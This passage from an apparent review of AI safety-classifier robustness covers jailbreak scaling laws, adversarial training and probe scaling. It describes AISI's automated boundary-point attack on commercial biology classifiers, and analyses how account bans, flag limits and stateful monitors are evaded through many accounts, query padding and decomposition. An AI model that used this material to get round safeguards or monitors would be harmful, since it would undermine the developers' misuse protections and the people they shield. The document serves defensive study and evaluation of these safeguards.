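For the attacker, extra computation worked much more predictably. Howe and colleagues fit this relation:

log₁₀(ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

Here ρ is the ASR, κ is the computation spent on the attack, and a and b are constants that differ between classifiers. The fraction ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so under the formula the odds grow in proportion to κ^a. The table shows how more computation would change the success rate of an attack that starts at 1% of texts, for two assumed values of a.

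| Attacker's computation | ASR if a = 1 | ASR if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1% | 1% |
| 10 times | 9% | 3% |
| 100 times | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 24% |

A classifier with a smaller *a* better withstands attacks that use a lot of computation, and larger classifiers often had a slightly smaller *a*. At high success rates, the formula implies that the share of unbroken texts falls as a power law in computation, much as it falls with the number of attempts in Hughes and colleagues' results.

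The computation an attack takes depends on the classifier's size as well as the number of attempts. Each step runs the text through the classifier, so 100 steps on a classifier ten times larger take about ten times the computation. Howe and colleagues therefore often express the attacker's computation as a share of the computation used in the model's original training, or pretraining. For the Pythia models, pretraining computation and the computation per attack step both grow in proportion to size, so an equal share means about the same number of steps.

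### Training on the attacks

Howe and colleagues did adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 texts, added the results to a pool, and then trained the classifier on 1,000 texts. Some of these came from the pool, and the others were ordinary texts, included so that the classifier could still do its original task. They strengthened the attacks over the rounds, from 8 steps of GCG to 64.

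On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the pretraining computation on each text succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. The training used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, only as much as attacking ten texts.

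Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each round required more. Classifiers that were harder to break at the start kept their advantage but did not increase it.

The protection carried over to some new attacks but not others. Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, and a GCG attack with twice as many steps. During training, the added string always came at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues placed it 90% of the way through, the larger classifiers kept most of their protection, but many of the smaller ones lost much of it. When they placed it at the start, classifiers of all sizes lacked reliable protection. An attacker who could guess what the training had covered might therefore need far fewer attempts than one using the attack the classifier was trained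 against.

### What ten times more training buys

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for an ASR of 2% against the defender's computation for adversarial training. Both scales are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means:

attacker's computation = k × (defender's computation)^s

The constant k depends on the classifier and the task. At s = 1, doubling the defender's spending would double the attacker's cost. Gleave described roughly that relation in 2024, but the slopes in the final paper are below 1 for every classifier size, so the attacker's cost grows more slowly than the defender's. This table uses assumed slopes to show how much the exact value matters.

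| Slope s | Attacker's cost after 10 times more training | Extra training needed to raise attacker's cost 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | about 2,150 times |

With a slope of 0.5, an attacker who needed 100 steps per text before would need about 316 after a tenfold increase in training.

Even with a slope below 1, attackers can end up using more extra compute than the defender. Suppose a defender increases its compute from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations, and the compute needed to attack each text rises from 10¹² to 3.2 × 10¹². The defender uses the extra 9 × 10¹⁵ operations once, while attackers need an extra 2.2 × 10¹² for every text. After about 4,200 texts, the attackers' extra compute exceeds the defender's. This holds only while each text needs its own attack, as in Howe and colleagues' tests.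 With a universal jailbreak, attackers would also need the extra compute only once.

Gleave says that defenders had to use orders of magnitude more compute than attackers to keep up, and that adversarial training would have to become far more efficient to be a viable defence. Howe and colleagues are more hopeful about large classifiers. In their plots, attackers need more compute to break a larger classifier that has had the same amount of adversarial training. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. Gleave replied in 2024 that larger models are also more valuable to break. A faster way of generating training attacks could also make the compute attackers need rise more steeply with the compute used for training, since Howe and colleagues used GCG, which is slow.

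There are several reasons to be careful about applying these slopes to a commercial safety classifier:

- The attackers had the classifier's weights or its scores, which customers of commercial systems mostly don't.
- An attack counted as a success if it changed a correct label in either direction. Making a harmless email look like spam counted, although an attacker gains nothing from making a harmless request look dangerous.
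- The harmlessness task is the closest to what a safety classifier does, and the classifiers were bad at it. Even before any attack, none reached 75% accuracy, where guessing would get about 50%.
- The 2% level describes the easiest texts to break. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular request may have to spend much more.
- No classifier that went through adversarial training had more than about 12 billion parameters, so any claim about much larger ones is an extrapolation.

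Developers can also use more computation when the classifier is running, by letting it reason longer before it decides. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* describes earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues in which language models that reasoned more were more robust to jailbreaks. The benefit faded when attackers had access to the model's gradients or could use inputs other than text, though *Get RICH or Die Scaling* argues that extra reasoning can still help in those cases.

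### Small budgets make training look better

The measured benefit of adversarial training also depends on the attack budget. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps to fool an ordinary classifier and 200 to fool an adversarially trained one. If the test stops at 100 steps, the attack success rates are 100% and 0%, which makes the training look completely effective. If the test continues to 500 steps, both rates are 100%. Neither result shows that the training made the attack take ten times as many steps.

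Tamber and colleagues report that testing with a small attack budget can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Their search scored 256 versions of a text at each step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 versions in all. They recorded the success rate and the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. That average underestimates the steps needed when many attacks fail, but it includes the failures, unlike Nasr and colleagues' medians.

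The paper tested search models, which score how relevant a passage is to a query, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, rather than safety classifiers. The problem is similar because the attacker changes a text to get a better score. Success is easier to judge, since for most of the paper's attacks it means that an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer outscores a good one, and nobody has to decide whether a reply is harmful.

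Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, as Howe and colleagues also found. Tamber and colleagues had more success training on a mixture of typing errors, gradient-guided word swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the numbers that represent each token. This could protect a model better against a given attack than training aimed only at that attack, and it improved the models' ordinary performance. Teaching models to give paraphrases similar scores added little robustness, so they left it out.

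The reward models also faced a more persistent attacker, the chatbot being trained. It keeps adjusting its answers to raise its reward and can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Adversarial training of the reward models reduced this exploitation.

### Predicting how well a probe will work

A probe reads the activations of the model it guards, so the relevant size is that model's. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They tried a linear probe that reads one layer at the last token, and the kind used in Cunningham and colleagues' combined system, which reads every layer at every token. The six tasks included detecting false statements, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections.

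They measured each probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With plenty of labels, the error fell to a floor that depended on the size of the guarded model:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions. For the all-layer probe detecting false statements on Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. With these values, doubling the model's size cuts the error floor by about 14%, and halving the floor takes a model about 23 times as large. The other families followed the same formula with different constants. Each doubling cut the floor by 24% for Qwen3.5 but only 7% for Ministral-3.

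A second formula adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B ÷ (B + D√N)

With no labels, the error is 0.5. As D grows, the last fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches the floor. For the same probe and models, B was 3,400. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. More labels would hardly help, because the floor is just under 0.10.

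These formulas can save a developer trial and error. When Wu and Wei fitted them to the smaller models in a family, the formulas predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. When either more labels or a larger model was clearly the cheaper way to reach a target error, the formulas correctly predicted which one 73% of the time.

These results don't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. Wu and Wei made their jailbreak examples by placing harmful and harmless requests inside 257 public templates and four standard encodings, and their prompt injections used 65 settings from existing benchmarks. The probes therefore had to recognise harm inside known disguises, but no attacker revised a prompt in response to a probe's score. The labels also came from a prepared collection rather than from attacks on the probe, so adding more of them is not adversarial training.

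A probe with a low error on this scale can also be unusable at the thresholds companies need. The best Qwen2.5 result for detecting false statements was an error of 0.056, or an AUROC of 0.944. The detector in the earlier example had about the same AUROC but caught no attacks of one type at a false positive rate of 5%.

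## How flags and account bans limit the number of attempts

In most of the tests so far, an attacker lost only time or money when an attempt failed. On a commercial system, each blocked request also leaves a record that the company can trace to an account. If the company closes accounts after a few flags, a search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries may end after the first twenty.

### An automated attack on two commercial systems

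The best evidence on this point comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) attacked the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use against biological misuse, using an automated search whose only feedback was whether the system blocked each request. They also ran the search against a simple classifier, a small OpenAI model with written instructions to block harmful prompts.

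| Target | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier (GPT-4.1 nano with instructions) | 25,000–30,000 | Not published |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 |
| OpenAI's input classifier, guarding GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 |

Breaking the commercial classifiers took over 20 times as many queries as breaking the simple one, but each query cost at most a twentieth of a cent. The search against Anthropic's classifiers used about twice as many queries as all the participants in the public demonstration of an earlier system made combined. Random attempts in the style of Best-of-N did not break even the simple classifier.

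The finished attacks worked on questions that the search had not used. Davies and colleagues scored the answers with a rubric that checks for specific technical details:

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, average of non-empty replies | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Attack, best result within 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Attack with basic extra prompting, average of non-empty replies | 68% | Not published |
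| Attack with basic extra prompting, best result within 50 queries | 80.4% | Not published |

The averages leave out attempts that the classifier blocked or the model refused, and they fall when those count as zero. The two companies' classifiers were also tested on different sets of questions, so the scores don't show that OpenAI's was weaker. Anthropic confirmed that the attack on its system would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty.

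An ordinary customer could not have repeated the attack for $330. Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they say that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban. They had also spent months developing the method. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary of the work, says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The query counts cover only the search for a way past the classifiers. They leave out the work people did to find the simple jailbreak that the team used to get past the guarded models' own refusals.

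Davies and colleagues conclude that a company probably can't stop this kind of attack by judging each exchange separately. They recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which means reviewing many requests from an account or group together. A search that produces a huge number of flags is easy to notice if someone counts them.

Both companies reproduced the attack and, according to AISI, developed measures against it. Anthropic's early findings were that probes may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text, that training on successful attacks may help a classifier recognise new ones, and that switching at random between two similar classifiers may help even if the attack can break each one. Davies and colleagues do not report how many more queries each measure would require of an attacker.

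### How many accounts an attack would need

Suppose an attack takes N queries, the classifier flags a share f of them, and the company closes an account after m flags. Then

accounts needed ≈ N × f ÷ m

Each account lasts about m ÷ f queries, which is 20 queries when f = 50% and m = 10. Davies and colleagues don't report f, so the next table uses several assumed values of f for the 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers.

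| Share of queries flagged | Ban after 1 flag | After 10 flags | After 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330,000 accounts | 33,000 | 3,300 |
| 10% | 66,000 | 6,600 | 660 |
| 1% | 6,600 | 660 | 66 |

If each new account costs the attacker $1 for a phone number or payment card, the 33,000 accounts in the top row would cost 100 times as much as the queries. The accounts in the bottom right corner would cost $66.

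Bans are much less effective against attacks that need few attempts. In Sharma and colleagues' automated test, random attempts from the fixed collection produced one harmful answer in about 23 tries. If accounts were banned after ten flags, an attacker would need only three accounts to make that many attempts, even if the classifier flagged every failure.

Padding an attack with harmless queries lowers f, the share of an account's queries that the classifier flags, but raises N, the total number of queries, so the number of flags stays about the same. A rule that counts flags therefore still works, but a rule based on f becomes easier to evade.

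The formula assumes that the ban takes effect immediately. If an account sends r queries per hour and the ban comes d hours after the last permitted flag, the account lasts for about

m ÷ f + r × d

queries. Davies and colleagues date their attack on GPT-5's classifier to 6–7 November 2025. If all 800,000 queries fell within those two days, the search averaged about 17,000 per hour. With f = 50%, m = 10 and instant bans, it would have needed 40,000 accounts. If each ban came an hour late and the attacker used one account at a time at full speed, 48 would have been enough. A limit on how many queries an account can send per hour would close most of this gap.

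Flags can also lower the attacker's chance of success before any ban. For example, OpenAI applies stricter refusals to higher-risk users. If an account gets ten attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, it has a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and an attacker would need about 10 accounts on average to succeed once. If the chance per attempt drops to 0.1% after the third failure, the account's chance of at least one success falls to 3.6%, and the attacker would need about 27 accounts.

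### What bans cost honest users

Setting m to 1 would stop attackers soonest, but it would also ban every honest user who gets a false flag. Suppose a service has 10 million honest users who each have 2,000 exchanges a year. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the average user gets one false flag a year. If false flags are independent, the number per user follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the share of users who reach m false flags.

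The table uses the rates for two Anthropic systems. The production version's rate is 0.05%. An earlier system added 0.38 percentage points, which Cunningham and colleagues say made it less practical to deploy. Some of the traffic counted in these rates may have been harmful, so they are upper estimates of the false alarm rates.

| Flags before a ban | Honest users banned per year at 0.05% | At 0.38% |
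|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 million | almost 10 million |
| 3 | 800,000 | 9.8 million |
| 5 | 37,000 | 8.8 million |
| 10 | about 1 | 2.4 million |

At the lower rate, raising the limit from three flags to ten would spare almost all of the honest users from a ban, but an attacker would need only about 30% as many accounts. This is a good trade for the company only because its classifier makes so few mistakes. At a rate of 0.38%, even a limit of ten would ban nearly a quarter of honest users.

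In practice, false flags are not independent, because they fall mostly on people whose work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect. A chemist who asks 2,000 questions a year and is flagged on 5% of them would get 100 flags, well past every limit in the table. Fable 5's biology classifier, as it was at launch, could have flagged an honest biologist ten times in an afternoon.

A company can ban fewer honest users by counting only recent flags, but a patient attacker can then stay just below the limit. If the company closes an account at ten flags in one day and f is 50%, an account can send about 18 queries a day indefinitely. An attacker with 1,000 such accounts would need 37 days to send 660,000 queries.

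Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. For the previous six months, Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The reversals set only a rough minimum for mistaken bans, since many people never appeal. The totals also cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so they don't show how many banned users were trying to jailbreak a model.

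### Attackers with thousands of accounts

Some attackers can get as many accounts as the first table lists. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. They bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

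A network of 20,000 accounts would be enough in six of the nine cases in that table. But those accounts lasted about 670 exchanges on average because distillation prompts look ordinary. An attack on a safety classifier would use up accounts much faster. The companies behind these campaigns also had far more money than most people who try to jailbreak a model.

Providers can counter attackers who use many accounts by linking those accounts. If ten flags anywhere in a linked group close the whole group, an attacker needs 33,000 separate groups, and adding accounts to a group doesn't help. Anthropic linked the distillation accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses, matching request data and synchronised timing. Anthropic caught one of the three campaigns, run by the company MiniMax, before it ended. That campaign involved over 13 million exchanges, about 20 times as many as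 the AISI team's search needed.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from reports like this that existing batch-level defences probably detect most attacks only after they happen. An attacker who has already finished a search loses little if the company then bans the accounts. The paper calls real-time detection an important open problem, and a hard one when attackers use many accounts in different places.

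### Recognising a series of related queries

Researchers first studied this kind of detection on image classifiers. Automated attacks on these classifiers usually send many nearly identical images, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) compared each query with earlier ones from the same account. *Blacklight* (2020) found that this method detected only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Later systems compare queries from all accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that the Blacklight system cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%.

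*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues that attackers can still get past such systems. Similar queries can also be harmless. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which look almost the same from one moment to the next.

Results for language models are weaker. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm over a conversation. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 12% of those. It flagged 15% of the other conversations, so a flag was slightly more likely when no jailbreak had succeeded. Each message in these attacks was polite and looked harmless by itself, so the monitor had little to add up.

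Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, looked at a user's whole history instead. They studied attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. On 50 biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6%, with up to 12 calls to GPT-5 per question. (The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the right answers were guesses.)

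Their monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller classifier trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. When attackers mixed in many harmless questions, false positives rose sharply for every version. None of these monitors is accurate enough to ban accounts automatically on a service where nearly everyone is honest.

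Brown and colleagues assumed that the company can trace all of an attacker's queries to one user. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, dropped that assumption. They imagine an ideal monitor that knows exactly what each request provides but can't tell which accounts pool their answers. Suppose attackers' accounts look just like honest users' new accounts. The monitor may block at most a share β of harmless requests that ask for the same things as the attackers, and an attacker may try each piece of a task up to R times. For the least protected task, the lowest success rate that the monitor can achieve is

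ASR = 1 − β ÷ (d × (R − (R − 1) × β))

or zero if this is negative. Here d is the share of those harmless requests that the monitor would have to block to stop every task when nobody retries. In one version of Sun and colleagues' data, d is about 25%. If β is 1%, attackers succeed 96% of the time with one try per piece and 99.2% with five.

Sun and colleagues tested ten practical defences on 91 programming tasks related to cyberattacks, with a limit of 1% on blocking harmless lookalike requests and 0.5% on blocking unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. On kinds of task not used to develop the defences, attackers got all the pieces they needed at least 99% of the time with one try and every time with two. In a separate test, an attacker who changed approach based on which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for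 one who never changed approach.

The defender does better if honest people make such requests from long-standing accounts, because the monitor can then be stricter with new accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that this works against an attacker with a fixed plan and no retries, but that the advantage disappears as retries increase. They suggest verifying identities, making new accounts harder to obtain, or controlling how people can use the answers.

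These results cover the hardest case for a defender, in which no single request deserves a flag. The AISI team's search is easier to spot because it repeatedly sets off the classifier. A company can count the flags without working out what such a user wants, although it still has to link the accounts.

Companies publish little about how well their monitoring works. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists action against individual users as a safeguard separate from the monitor that reads conversations. For Astra, OpenAI says it improved how well its safeguards use context from several conversations. Neither statement includes a detection rate.

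### Patching after the first successes

Flags help a company stop a search for a jailbreak, but they don't reveal a finished jailbreak, because a successful attempt is one that the classifier didn't flag. They also don't reveal a search on another company's model. To find jailbreaks that its flags miss, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on past traffic, pays for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for them.

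Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well a company could block similar attacks after discovering one. They used six known kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each protected by Meta's Llama Guard 2 as an input classifier. For each kind, they took a single successful example, had a language model write about 1,000 similar ones, and retrained the classifier on them together with harmless prompts. They then tested it on new attacks of the same six kinds and on variants it had not seen.

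The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240, and of the variants by more than 15. If an attack worked 30% of the time before the retraining, it would have taken about three attempts on average to succeed. After the retraining, the same attack would take at least 800 attempts on average, and a variant at least 50. With a limit of ten flags per account and a classifier that flags nearly every failure, 50 attempts would use up about five accounts.

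Retraining barely raised the refusal rate on harmless WildChat prompts, partly because Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to keep that rate steady. The classifier had also trained on other WildChat prompts, so the effect on harmless prompts from other sources could be larger. Writing more examples per jailbreak greatly improved the defence, and usually helped more than using a more capable model to write them.

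Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, so no attacker could study the patched classifier and try again. They also assumed the company would recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. In practice, Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 took almost three weeks, and anyone who already knows a working method can use it freely until a patch arrives.

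## Judging a bypass of a deployed system

The harm people can do with a jailbreak before a company patches it depends on what the jailbreak gets the model to help with. Attack success rates don't reflect this, because a vague answer to one question and help with an entire cyberattack each count as one success.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Davies concentrates on universal jailbreaks because breadth matters most in long projects. Suppose a project requires 20 answers that the safeguards block. If each answer requires its own jailbreak and each jailbreak takes five hours to find, the attacker needs 100 hours. A universal jailbreak that took 50 hours to find would halve that time, and the attacker could reuse it in the next project.

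The method also has to produce useful help, and other people have to be able to repeat it. A jailbreak that works only when an expert builds special software and retries for days is much less dangerous than one that a beginner can copy from a web page.

Finally, an attacker gains little from an answer that is easy to get elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so a jailbreak helps the attacker only to the extent that Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, shows that this difference varies by task. In a test of building working exploits from known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description, the rates were 83.8% and 78.1%. The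 same jailbreak could therefore help someone building exploits far more than someone reproducing known vulnerabilities.

### How long expert teams needed

UK AISI measures how long its expert red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to jailbreak because the expert found a publicly known weakness that still worked. The later one took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. This roughly 40-fold increase is in the time needed to find a method, not to copy a published one. Both attacks got the model to answer a high share of the harmful requests, although AISI notes that this doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

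AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Davies says the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, and those from others about five hours. Even on a well-defended model, a jailbreak could take about ten minutes for subjects to which the company had devoted less effort. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded.

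In April 2026, AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity query it had supplied, including ones where the model acts as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. In separate tests by outside red-teamers, the final setup blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had found and verified. This shows that OpenAI had fixed those jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how long a new one would take to find. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI added probes and trained its safeguards to cover more of the universal jailbreaks its automated attacks had found.

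OpenAI judged jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra by a different standard in results published in September 2026. Four private red-teaming companies attacked the model with grey-box access. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked behaviour that its policies forbid, then whether the jailbroken model could still do the work. For cybersecurity, it measured this ability with ExploitBench, a benchmark of building software exploits. None of the four companies found a jailbreak that met these criteria, but OpenAI does not say how many hours they spent.

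OpenAI's own testers, who had more access, did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, so the outside companies' failure to find one doesn't show that none existed. OpenAI says it has since put mitigations in place. One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on one chip, counting only the computation by the model under attack.

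### Did testers find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, seems to contradict this. Citing the Fable 5 system card, it reports that AISI developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it within days.

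The system card supports both statements. Within a few hours, AISI's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive cybersecurity, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task with software tools. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, a limit that CNAS's summary leaves out. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "universal" only if it unblocks most or all cybersecurity tasks at once, and AISI's didn't meet that standard.

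The answer could change with a different definition of "universal". In its trends report, UK AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, so a method that gets answers to many kinds of single question might qualify even if it fails on long tasks. AISI was also still testing when Anthropic released the model, and was working on changes it thought might make the attack succeed on long tasks. As of 30 June, Anthropic still reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

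These times do not show that Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.5. AISI says its time on Fable 5 does not measure relative robustness, because the testing period was short and AISI had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They were bypassed much sooner than that for single questions, but for complete long tasks they held for as long as AISI tested them.

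Other testers had less success, though several attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's:

- Trajectory Labs used one method to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. It then spent about five more days on the automated search that AISI had used against Anthropic's biology classifiers, and found no universal jailbreak.
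- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.
- ALICE found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests but could not get the model to complete any of the set tasks.
- An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 itself, and none of them got an answer to a single harmful question. This fits with the finding in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) that fixed disguises had almost stopped working.

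Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran two bounties. In the public one, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. The private bounty, on Fable 5 itself, received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. That result adds little evidence, because if submissions succeeded as rarely as attempts in the public bounty, one in 50,000, the chance of any success in 2,000 would be only about 4%.

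Participants in the bounties worked under limits that real attackers may not face. They could not automate attacks on a large scale or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and it had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and also had legitimate uses.

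The next table compares the main results.

| System and tester | Subject | What the testers had | What they achieved | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, AISI | Biology | Partnership with the developer | Universal jailbreak, using a known weakness | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later, AISI | Biology | Partnership with the developer | Universal jailbreak, newly developed | Over 7 hours |
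| GPT-5.5, AISI | Cybersecurity | Test version and queries from OpenAI | Harmful content on every query, including agent tasks | 6 hours |
| Fable 5, AISI | Cybersecurity | Launch version of the safeguards | Answers to single questions | A few hours |
| Fable 5, AISI | Cybersecurity | Launch version of the safeguards | Some steps of longer tasks | About 2 more days |
| Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, Trajectory Labs | Cybersecurity | Example tasks from Anthropic | One Firefox exploit | 5 days to adapt an existing method |
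| GPT-6 Astra, four companies | Includes cybersecurity | Feedback from each stage of the safeguards | Nothing that met OpenAI's severity criteria | Not published |

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CNAS, this was the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

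The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

The government's published reasons are brief. According to CNAS, the administration said that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw the model. Anthropic says that the government did not explain its national security concern in the letter and had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that such a finding should not force it to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases.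 But it supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

As its main evidence, Anthropic reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same work. It also reports that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as part of their safety margin.

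This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a test on flaws that weaker models can find doesn't show whether the technique would work on harder ones. Anthropic's description of the case as minor also fits poorly with the categories it published later, which list developing exploits as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The model had written exploit code in one instance.

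Outside critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) presents the bypass as a failure of safeguards that were supposed to prevent the model's use in cyberattacks. By that standard, every system AISI has reported on has failed, since AISI broke them all. CNAS argues that jailbreaks should surprise nobody and that the government lacked a process for judging how serious this one was. It recommends that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. Testing variants would help show whether a technique that worked on easy targets also works on hard ones.

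Other claims about Fable 5 from the same month used different standards. An AI researcher publicly announced a jailbreak, but Anthropic told the news site SecurityWeek that the post showed only how to keep the model responding after it refused. It said a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards, including the separate classifiers, and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, tried jailbreaks from its own catalogue, and 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so the drop from 91 to 11 probably overstates the improvement.

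### The return and its cost

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

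The remaining cases could still add up for someone who kept trying and avoided a ban, but Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

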